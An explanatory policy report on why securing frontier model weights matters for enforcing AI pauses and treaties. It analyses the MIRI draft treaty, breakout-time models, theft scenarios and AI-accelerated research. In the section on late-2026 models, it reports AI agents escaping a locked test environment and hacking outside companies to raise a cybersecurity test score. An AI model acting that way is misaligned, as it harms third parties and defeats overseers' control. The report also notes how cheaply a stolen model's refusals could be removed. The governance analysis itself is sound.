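# Model weight security as a condition for enforceable AI pauses and treaties

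## What are model weights, and what does an AI pause restrict?

An AI pause is an agreed halt to, or cap on, training more capable artificial intelligence models. It can be a short moratorium or a treaty between states. Proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability at the time. A pause limits what developers may build next, but the models they have already built remain. Each is a file of numbers, called weights, that a computer can copy like any other file.

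### Weights and the file that holds them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The weights are the multipliers in that arithmetic, and they hold what the model learns during training. They start as random values. The developer's software then feeds the model a stretch of text, measures the error in its predictions, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

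The American research organisation RAND (2024) singled out weights as the part of an AI system most worth guarding, because the computing, training data and improvements in method that make a model expensive all go into them. Someone who has the weights needs only suitable chips and the model's architecture to run it. The architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, is a much smaller piece of information that many employees have to know. RAND adds that a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

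The size of a model's weight file is the number of parameters (in practice, the number of weights) times the bytes each one takes up. Most leading developers keep both figures private, but Moonshot AI published them for its Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format. Four bits are half a byte, so the weights should take up about 1.4 terabytes. *27th July 2026* (Willison, 2026) puts the actual download at 1.56 terabytes. Most of the difference probably comes from scaling factors stored alongside the weights and from parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes. This kind of compression has kept files manageable as models have grown. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took up roughly 700 gigabytes, according to Our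 World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems*, so Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many parameters in a little over twice the space.

A 1.56-terabyte file fits on one ordinary two-terabyte drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second network link would transfer it in about 21 minutes. Copying it costs almost nothing, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. The file's size does help defenders, because, as RAND points out, terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice or block than a short document.

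Producing a frontier model's weights is expensive. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu observe that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. Someone who steals the weights avoids even that expense. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg puts the cost of the most expensive known training run at roughly ten times what it was for GPT-4 in 2023.

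### Training, post-training and inference

Three activities use AI chips, and they need them in very different amounts. Two units help in comparing them.

FLOP (floating-point operations) are the individual arithmetic steps in a computation, and their total number measures the size of a training run. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Larger undisclosed runs may well exist.

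An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates a chip's value in H100-equivalents by dividing its rated speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two thirds of one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world has around 20 million H100-equivalents.

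First training, or pre-training, is the long run that turns random numbers into a working model. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a run by dividing its FLOP by the speed the chips actually achieve, which gives chip-hours, and multiplying by the hourly rental price. If Grok 4's whole run had used H100s at a quarter of their rated 16-bit speed, at $2 an hour, it would have taken about 560 million chip-hours and cost about $1.1 billion. Both assumptions are within the ranges Denain and Wu use. That is equivalent to about 230,000 chips running for a hundred days. The chips have to exchange data constantly as they adjust the weights, so developers normally put them in a few very large data centres with fast links.

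Post-training is further training of a model that already works. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, reason at length, write software, or refuse certain requests. It usually takes far less computation than initial training, though the gap has narrowed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, in part because OpenAI had decided that scaling up post-training gave better results. Much of this newer post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task and the software strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Producing these attempts means running the model, so a large share of the work looks like ordinary use, which makes it harder to write a rule about "training".

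Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, and memory is often the constraint. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so twenty H100s could just hold Kimi K3's weights, with little memory left for running the model. Newer chips hold more, and the model card lists a Dell server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible. Each token takes little computation. Kimi K3 activates 104 billion of its parameters at a time, and at the usual approximation of two operations per active parameter, one token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The computation that went into Grok 4 would be enough to generate more than two quadrillion such tokens.

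Someone with stolen weights can run a frontier model cheaply on one server, but needs data centres to run enough copies to do the work of a hundred thousand researchers. For scale, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and split its computing that year roughly evenly between research and inference. H100-equivalents are only a rough guide to who could run that many copies, because they measure arithmetic alone. A November 2026 report by Jason Li, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, also compares inference chips by their memory and the links between them.

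### What a pause restricts, and what makes it enforceable

Proposals for a pause generally start with large training runs, setting a threshold in FLOP and forbidding or licensing anything above it. The size of a run is an imperfect proxy for how dangerous the resulting model will be, but inspectors may be able to measure size, and they cannot yet reliably measure danger. Most proposals also control chips, since these are physical objects made by a few companies. Some also restrict research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, does so because better algorithms can make models more capable even under a ban on large runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how outsiders could check compliance with such a rule.

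States will not rely on each other's word that they are complying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification as whatever gives one party more confidence that another is keeping the rules, typically by detecting violations. To verify a cap on training, they describe a series of checks in which inspectors locate the AI chips, set aside the sites too small to matter, and then establish that the remaining sites do not have enough unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden training run. Each check has problems. For example, several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips apiece might train one model together over a network, so there is no fixed size below which a site can be ignored. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on initial training, and say that agreements may later have to cover post-training or inference too.

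Detection is only useful if it comes early enough. Arms controllers have a term for this from nuclear diplomacy, where breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb if it dropped all restraint. For AI, breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from what the agreement permits to a dangerous capability. A pause is enforceable when

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

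If the sum is longer, the other parties learn of the violation too late to do much about it, and a government that expects this has little reason to sign.

Breakout time can shrink even while everyone complies with a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause with one of them six months behind. The same chips can be used to serve customers, do safety research or advance capabilities, and the pause stops only the last of these uses. Gan assumes that the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months and that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power. After two years of an honest pause, each country has sixteen times the chips, and a cheat could do research four times as fast as on the first day. The country behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier in secret at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years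 in. By month 19, the time left to respond is so short that the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. Gan presents these figures as an illustration, not a forecast, and cheaper monitoring would delay that point. But it is hard to dispute that breakout time shrinks while chips keep accumulating. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that a single site could do that many runs in one month. GPT-4 had been the frontier less than three years earlier.

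In Gan's model, the country that is behind has to catch up through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. A country with a copy of the leader's weights would draw level as soon as it had them running.

### How weights leave permitted hands

Escaped weights are weights held by someone whom the agreement does not allow to hold them. They can get there in several ways.

- An outsider steals them. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service breaks into the developer's systems, or those of a cloud company that runs the model, and copies the file.
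- An insider takes them. Employees and contractors have legitimate access, and may act for money, under threat or out of conviction. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require staff to read the full weights, so a developer can narrow this route a good deal.
- They leak by accident or carelessness. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, of a leak involving one of the most capable models of its time: a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023, after the company had shared it with selected researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither company could call the copies back.
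- The holder passes them on deliberately. A company might supply a customer whom the agreement excludes, or a government might supply an ally.
- A signatory keeps them. A state that lawfully holds the weights makes a hidden copy before it hands over, seals or deletes the original, and later breaks the agreement or walks out of it.

A developer's defences protect mainly against theft, insiders and leaks, and offer no protection against a government that owns the building and employs the guards. The draft treaty lists covert programmes run by its own member states as one of the two main threats to it, along with countries that never join. Such a programme would start from a much better position if it already had a frontier model's weights.

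Some developers lawfully publish their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, which anyone may download, adapt and run on their own machines, as Leung (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. Holding a copy of such a model breaks no rule, and RAND leaves open-weight models out of its study because there is no value in protecting particular copies of a file that is free to all. An agreement could forbid future releases above some level of capability, but it could not undo past ones.

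Scher and Thiergart see strong security for unreleased weights as a verification tool in its own right, because if a model cannot leave a data centre, inspectors can learn how people are using it by monitoring that data centre. They list protection against theft among the measures that require an early start. Most methods of enforcing a pause, though, rely on counting chips and detecting training runs, and a person can copy existing weights with no training run and hardly any chips. A limit on new training may therefore achieve little if existing weights are not secure.

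## What do current pause proposals say about models that already exist?

The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 for slowing or stopping AI development focus on models that have not been built yet. In a draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, also argues explicitly for letting existing models run. Its reasons date from August 2025, and one of them no longer applies to the strongest models of late 2026.

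### The limits in the MIRI draft

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until someone can build it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades. They set three limits on training:

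- Above 10²² FLOP, a run needs permission. The developer reports it in advance and opens its code and data to the treaty's technical body. US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, post-training is illegal. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

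These numbers are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took roughly 500 times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of computation can achieve.

To enforce the limits, governments have to know where the chips are. Any connected group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, with serial numbers where available, and would update it at least every 90 days. Smaller clusters could stay where they are. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed,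 would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate they would pass the post-training limit after 73 days, so a small undeclared cluster would be much more useful for modifying an existing model than for building a new one.

The memory limit helps with the largest models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,560, so a cluster that holds all the weights in its chips' memory would exceed the limit. Smaller models fit under it, as would a more heavily compressed copy of Kimi K3.

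Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The treaty would ban training any more models above that threshold, but anyone who already has one could keep running it. States would have to register their chips, but none of the fifteen articles, as MIRI's *Summary* describes them, creates a register of weights or requires anyone to hand over or delete them. The seventh article comes closest to a security rule. It has the technical body coordinate "fit-for-purpose security standards" at monitored facilities, but MIRI does not specify what level of attacker these standards should withstand.

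The draft places stricter rules on the models it permits than on stronger models trained before the treaty. A developer training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished version. The technical body would have to maintain "robust security practices", and inspectors could not carry storage devices out of the building. A company whose pre-treaty model took hundreds of times more computation would have none of these reporting duties for that model, even though it would be a more attractive target for theft.

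### Why the draft lets old models run

The case is partly practical, because developers have already published the weights of many models above the limit, and Scher and colleagues do not think anyone can stop people from using them. They do think governments can prevent large modifications, which is the purpose of the 10²³ limit on post-training.

That limit still allows substantial modification. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train on about 160 billion more tokens. A run of up to 16 billion tokens would stay below 10²² FLOP and would not have to be reported. Sixteen billion tokens is far fewer than the trillions used in a first training run, but it is ample for adapting a model to one field of work. Someone might also evade the limit by splitting a large job into many small runs.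 The draft bans training methods designed to evade the thresholds, but inspectors would have to notice the pattern to enforce the ban.

Allowing existing models also gives states a political incentive to join. Members could keep using their chips for services such as the existing versions of ChatGPT, while states outside would lose access to new chips. Scher and colleagues compare this to the nuclear bargain that lets countries without nuclear weapons have reactors if they accept inspection. They considered destroying the world's AI chips instead, which would lengthen breakout time because a violator would first have to build chip factories. But they judged that monitoring could work well enough that the extra time was not clearly worth losing the chips' benefits.

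Inspectors would also find it easier to check for training than to judge what a running model is doing. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so a data centre made to connect its chips with slow cables can serve customers but cannot easily train a large model. Inspectors could enforce this without reading any customer's conversations, but they would need to know a lot about an existing model's work to establish that it is not doing something dangerous.

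All of this depends on a judgement about what existing models can do. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, these models did not obviously seem capable enough that running them would substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. If a trained model could cause catastrophic harm merely by being run, or could substantially automate AI development, they wrote, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training. They warned that such controls would be more invasive, and that checking them might become impossible if capabilities advanced far enough first.

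The second condition matters because research can make a cap on training less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could train a model as capable as Grok 4 within the 10²⁴ limit in a little less than six years. If the requirement fell ninefold each year, it would take less than three. The draft prohibits this kind of research, whether people or AI models do it. But a model working on better training algorithms in a monitored data centre has much the same power draw and network traffic as a model answering customers.

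### Does the reasoning hold for the models of late 2026?

The practical argument is at least as strong as it was, because Moonshot has published Kimi K3 and cannot take it back, but the judgement about capability has held up much less well.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei gives one reason for slowing down: progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. That is close to the second condition in the MIRI draft. Anthropic develops and sells the Claude models and benefits if people think they are powerful, but Amodei was arguing for a slower pace for his own company, and other people in the industry hold similar views. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that more than 1,200 AI company employees signed a July letter stating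 that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories added that it was hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress.

Amodei's other reason was an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A rule that limited only new training would not have covered this incident, because the harm came from running models during a test of their abilities.

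Amodei acknowledges that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, behaving equally badly, could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast partly concerns models that do not exist yet. But the August 2025 judgement that running the models that existed then was not much of a problem is hard to extend to agents that break into companies unprompted and help develop their successors. By the draft's own standard, an agreement signed now should probably cover inference.

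This particularly weakens the case for leaving unpublished frontier models alone. The practical argument for exempting existing models applies only to weights that are already public. A few companies hold the strongest models privately, and a treaty could still restrict who has copies and what they do with them. The draft's main justification for not doing so was the belief that these models were not very dangerous to run. Controls on inference also work only if the model is running somewhere inspectors can see. Monitoring the original data centre does not help if someone has taken a copy elsewhere, so the draft's warning about inference fairly directly implies a need for secure weights.

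### A slower frontier instead of a frozen one

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*. The Japanese website Timewell dates it to 9 July 2026 and describes it as a 90-page, year-by-year account of a deal between the United States and China, backed by verification. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation and calls it the least bad plan it knows of.

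In their summary of an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. The alternatives include sabotaging China's AI programme (Plan B), using some of the American lead for safety work (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S). The MIRI draft is much closer to Plan S than to Plan A.

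A single theft of model weights is worse under a halt, as in the MIRI draft, than under a slowdown. If the permitted frontier keeps moving, a stolen model loses value as lawful models overtake it, and a thief who cannot train gradually falls behind. Under a halt, a stolen frontier model remains at the frontier for as long as everyone else keeps the agreement.

Slower development, however, would keep producing new weight files, each more capable than the last, and the final ones before 2040 would be close to superintelligence. Security that was adequate in the first year might be far too weak by the tenth. A halt would at least keep the number of files that need protection from growing.

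### What the companies and their employees propose

The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calls on Washington to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but it does not propose a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says the tools are meant for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the letter. Better protection for weights would be a sensible tool to include, but the request does not single it out and contains no rule for existing models.

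Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training.

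Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. He proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without humans to slow it down), and pacing the frontier. Weight security is not one of the five, though a law could include it under risk assessment or auditing.

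The speed limit is unusual because it restricts the use of a model after training. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. During the wait, the developer has the weights but forgoes one of their most valuable uses. Someone who had stolen the weights could use them for research from the first day and gain up to three months on the developer, so the wait is safe only if the weights are protected from theft.

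Published weights fall outside these restrictions. Willison (2026) quotes a July statement in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on such weights. In it, he also called for action against industrial-scale distillation, the training of rival models on a stronger model's outputs.

Legislation could also cap what a finished model can do, for instance by setting a maximum score on an agreed test. This cap would be easier to extend to existing weights than a FLOP threshold. Inspectors with access to the weights could test a model of any age, but they would need records of its training to determine its FLOP count.

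The US government has preferred voluntary measures. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei notes that the accord also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators.

### What the United States and China have agreed

During Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither passage limits training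 or sets any rule about model weights.

On 10 November, before a further meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), published a week after Xi's visit.

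EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that, as of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. A criminal group's theft of a frontier model could reasonably qualify. But a government would have less reason to warn the other side if it suspected that side of the theft.

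MIRI suggests that countries work toward its treaty in stages. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and each would track its own chips. They would then set up secure communication channels, make regular disclosures about powerful systems, and give advance notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits on training only after that. The incident channel is part of the second stage, but it was agreed without the disclosures or advance notice that MIRI would include, so several steps remain before the treaty.

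| Proposal | Limit on new training | Rule for existing weights | Security requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty (November 2025) | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²² | May keep running; post-training banned above 10²³ FLOP | Standards at monitored facilities, level unspecified |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026) | None; asks for tools to slow development | None in its request | None in its request |
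| Amodei's principles for legislation (November 2026) | Speed limits and pacing, but no pause | Waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next | Not a separate principle |
| US-China agreement (September 2026) | None | None | None |

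## How would escaped weights undermine a pause?

A country that breaks a pause has to cover two distances. It has to get from its own best model to the frontier where the pause began, and then from that frontier to a capability dangerous enough to matter:

breakout time = time to draw level with the frontier + time to get from the frontier to danger.

Anyone with a stolen copy of the best existing model skips almost all the work of matching it. They may also get from there to a dangerous model faster, because the stolen model can help with the research. If the stolen model is already dangerous to run, breakout time falls to however long it takes to find servers and load the file. Inspectors would not get any faster, and they might start later, since a copied file can sit on a drive for years, using no chips, until its holder decides to break the agreement.

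### What sixteen chips can do with a stolen model

The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s undeclared. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, those chips would reach the draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. At that speed, training Grok 4 would take about a thousand years. Someone who had stolen a model of that size could skip that training and start post-training immediately.

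That is enough for a lot of post-training. For a model with a trillion parameters that activates 40 billion of them for each token, 10²³ FLOP would cover about 400 billion tokens. Removing the model's trained refusals might need only a few million tokens of examples, which the cluster could process in minutes.

Memory is a tighter constraint than speed, since the cluster has only 1,280 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, 1,000 at 8 bits and 2,000 at 16 bits. The cluster could therefore run the model at 4 or 8 bits but not at 16, though 8 bits would leave much less room for the text the model is processing.

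Post-training every weight takes far more memory. The usual method stores a working copy of each weight, a gradient (the direction to shift it), a more precise master copy and two running averages of past gradients. These take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for the whole model. That is 12.5 times the cluster's memory and would fill 200 H100s.

There are two ways around this. One is low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If the additions were 1 percent of the model, they would need about 160 gigabytes on top of the 500 for the compressed original, and the job would fit. The technique works well for adapting a model to a field or changing its style, but less well for teaching it much that is new. The other way is to keep most of the data in the servers' ordinary memory or on drives, which the draft's limit does not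 count. Moving the data back and forth would slow the work, and the 73-day estimate already assumes that the chips run at half their rated speed, a figure Scher and colleagues call optimistic.

Reinforcement learning would be even slower, because generating attempts at a task usually leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. So a small hidden cluster could adapt a stolen frontier model and remove its safeguards, but it would struggle to repeat the kind of post-training that now produces much of a frontier model's ability.

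### Gan's model of a rival catching up

For a state with far more than 16 chips, the question is how much time theft would save. Gan models the time a country needs to catch up without stealing anything. The model places a leader and a follower on an index of capability that runs from zero, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to one, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's progress each month has two sources:

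follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

In Gan's model, the follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Its research speeds up as it gets more chips and better models. Gan sets the diffusion rate, δ, at 10.6 percent, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. At the start, diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

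When the leader halts, the gap narrows and diffusion slows. The follower then relies increasingly on its own research, which is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same date and capability. This is why Gan's follower, six months behind, needs 12 months to catch up. But Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project and chooses the rates of diffusion and research to fit them. A follower that kept the same pace with less diffusion and more research of its own would catch up sooner.

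Gan then asks whether monitoring could deter the follower from cheating. In the example, which uses invented payoffs, each country gets 2.5 from an agreement that both keep, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1.0 from an open race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the leader restarts and both countries are back in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent. The less time inspectors have, the more intensive the monitoring must be to reach that chance, and neither country will accept a monitoring burden greater than the 1.5 more it gets from cooperating than it would from racing.

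At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, both of these requirements can be met only if inspectors have at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time shrinks to that length by month 18.9 of the pause, after which the agreement is no longer worth its cost. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8. If the leader needed a month to restart its programme, the agreement would stop being worth its cost earlier, at month 14.8.

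The more evenly matched two rivals are, the less time a cheat needs to get ahead. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months through its own research, and at the baseline cost no agreement would be possible. If the two countries had equally capable models, either would be ahead as soon as it cheated, and no amount of monitoring would deter it. For equals, Gan therefore considers how large a lead a cheat needs for the breakout to be decisive. An agreement can last until month 12.4 if the cheat needs as much progress as a country makes in the first 12 months at full speed, but it can never start if six months' worth is enough.

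### Adding theft to the model

In Gan's model, the follower learns from the leader but cannot steal from it, so the rest of this calculation extends the model. A theft closes the gap between them at once. If a breakout succeeds as soon as the follower catches up, theft leaves no time to respond, and monitoring cannot save the agreement.

But theft only makes the rivals equal in capability. The follower still has the same chips and staff, and it can learn nothing more from the paused leader. The table applies Gan's formulas to the harder goal of getting as far beyond the frozen frontier as a leader would in its first 12 months at full speed. It assumes the leader stays paused throughout.

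| Violator | Months to draw level, from the start of the pause | Months to the harder goal, from the start | Months to the harder goal, after two years of pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's follower, without theft | 12.0 | 39.2 | 20.7 |
| Gan's follower, with stolen weights | 0 | 37.3 | 18.5 |
| Rival with equal chips, six months behind, without theft | 4.4 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Rival with equal chips, with stolen weights | 0 | 12.0 | 3.9 |

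In Gan's analysis, stealing the weights gets a follower to the frontier a year sooner, but to a goal well beyond it only about two months sooner. Without theft, the follower spends the first year catching up while its stock of chips quadruples, so it then advances faster than if it had stolen the weights and started from the frontier a year earlier with fewer chips. A rival with equal chips also saves only about two months, but that is a larger share of its 14 months. After two years of pause, that rival would reach the harder goal in less than 6.89 months with or without the weights.

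So theft is devastating if the danger lies at the frontier, but much less important if it lies far beyond. Gan makes the related point that a temporary lead from any kind of cheating matters only if the cheat can do something decisive while it lasts. In this calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen frontier, but the leader restarts after 36 months as scheduled and still reaches the top of the index first, at month 39.6.

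The table may understate what a thief gains. In Gan's calibration, a follower whose model is six months behind the frontier becomes only about 14 percent more productive at research by switching to the leader's model. If the newest models help researchers much more than that, theft saves more time.

### How much do current models speed up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where staff from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though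 it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate relies largely on an index that combines scores from many tests, and it varies with the choice of data. The main analysis gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, other analyses of the tests range from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

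Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers' labour must become to double the rate of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Because progress also comes from larger training runs, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra settles on roughly ten, with wide uncertainty, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

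OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, often several at once, to write code and run experiments, but people still set the priorities, assess the results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the agents' performance as uneven.

Current models seem to make skilled researchers much faster without yet replacing them. A state with a good AI laboratory would therefore gain a lot from stolen weights, but a criminal group with no researchers would gain much less, at least for building a successor model.

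The models that help most may also be ones that outsiders have never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that, from released models alone, one could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's internal models. This makes unreleased weights particularly attractive to steal and makes it hard for outsiders to judge what a thief would gain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure even in public models.

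### Would a thief have the chips and the know-how?

A stolen copy does not improve by itself. In the extended model, the follower's rate of progress drops to about a fifth of what it was just before the theft, because it has nothing left to learn from the leader. This is a good reason not to equate a theft with a successful breakout, but it is less reassuring under a halt, when the copy can stay at the frontier without improving.

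The shortage of chips is a more serious problem for a thief. Anthropic's researchers had an enormous amount of computing power when they became faster. We can estimate how a thief would do with less by using Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Suppose a thief has as many researchers as Anthropic but one hundredth of the computing power for experiments. Without AI, the thief would find better algorithms at a tenth of the pace Anthropic managed before AI was much help. If stolen weights made the thief's researchers ten times as productive, the thief's speed would more than triple, but only to about a third of that pace.

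Even the tenfold gain in labour requires many chips. Willison (2026) describes a chart showing that OpenAI's researchers each spent about $150 a day on AI agents in July 2026 and roughly $600 by late August. At $2 an hour per chip, $600 would rent twelve or thirteen H100s for a full day. So 16 undeclared H100s could give about one researcher the same level of help, or several researchers if OpenAI counts usage at retail prices well above its costs. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that the companies have something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users.

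By contrast, a state that steals a model may have large data centres that the agreement allows. The chips in them would be serving customers under inspection, so the state would have to divert them secretly or expel the inspectors. It could then use the stolen model for research on a large scale.

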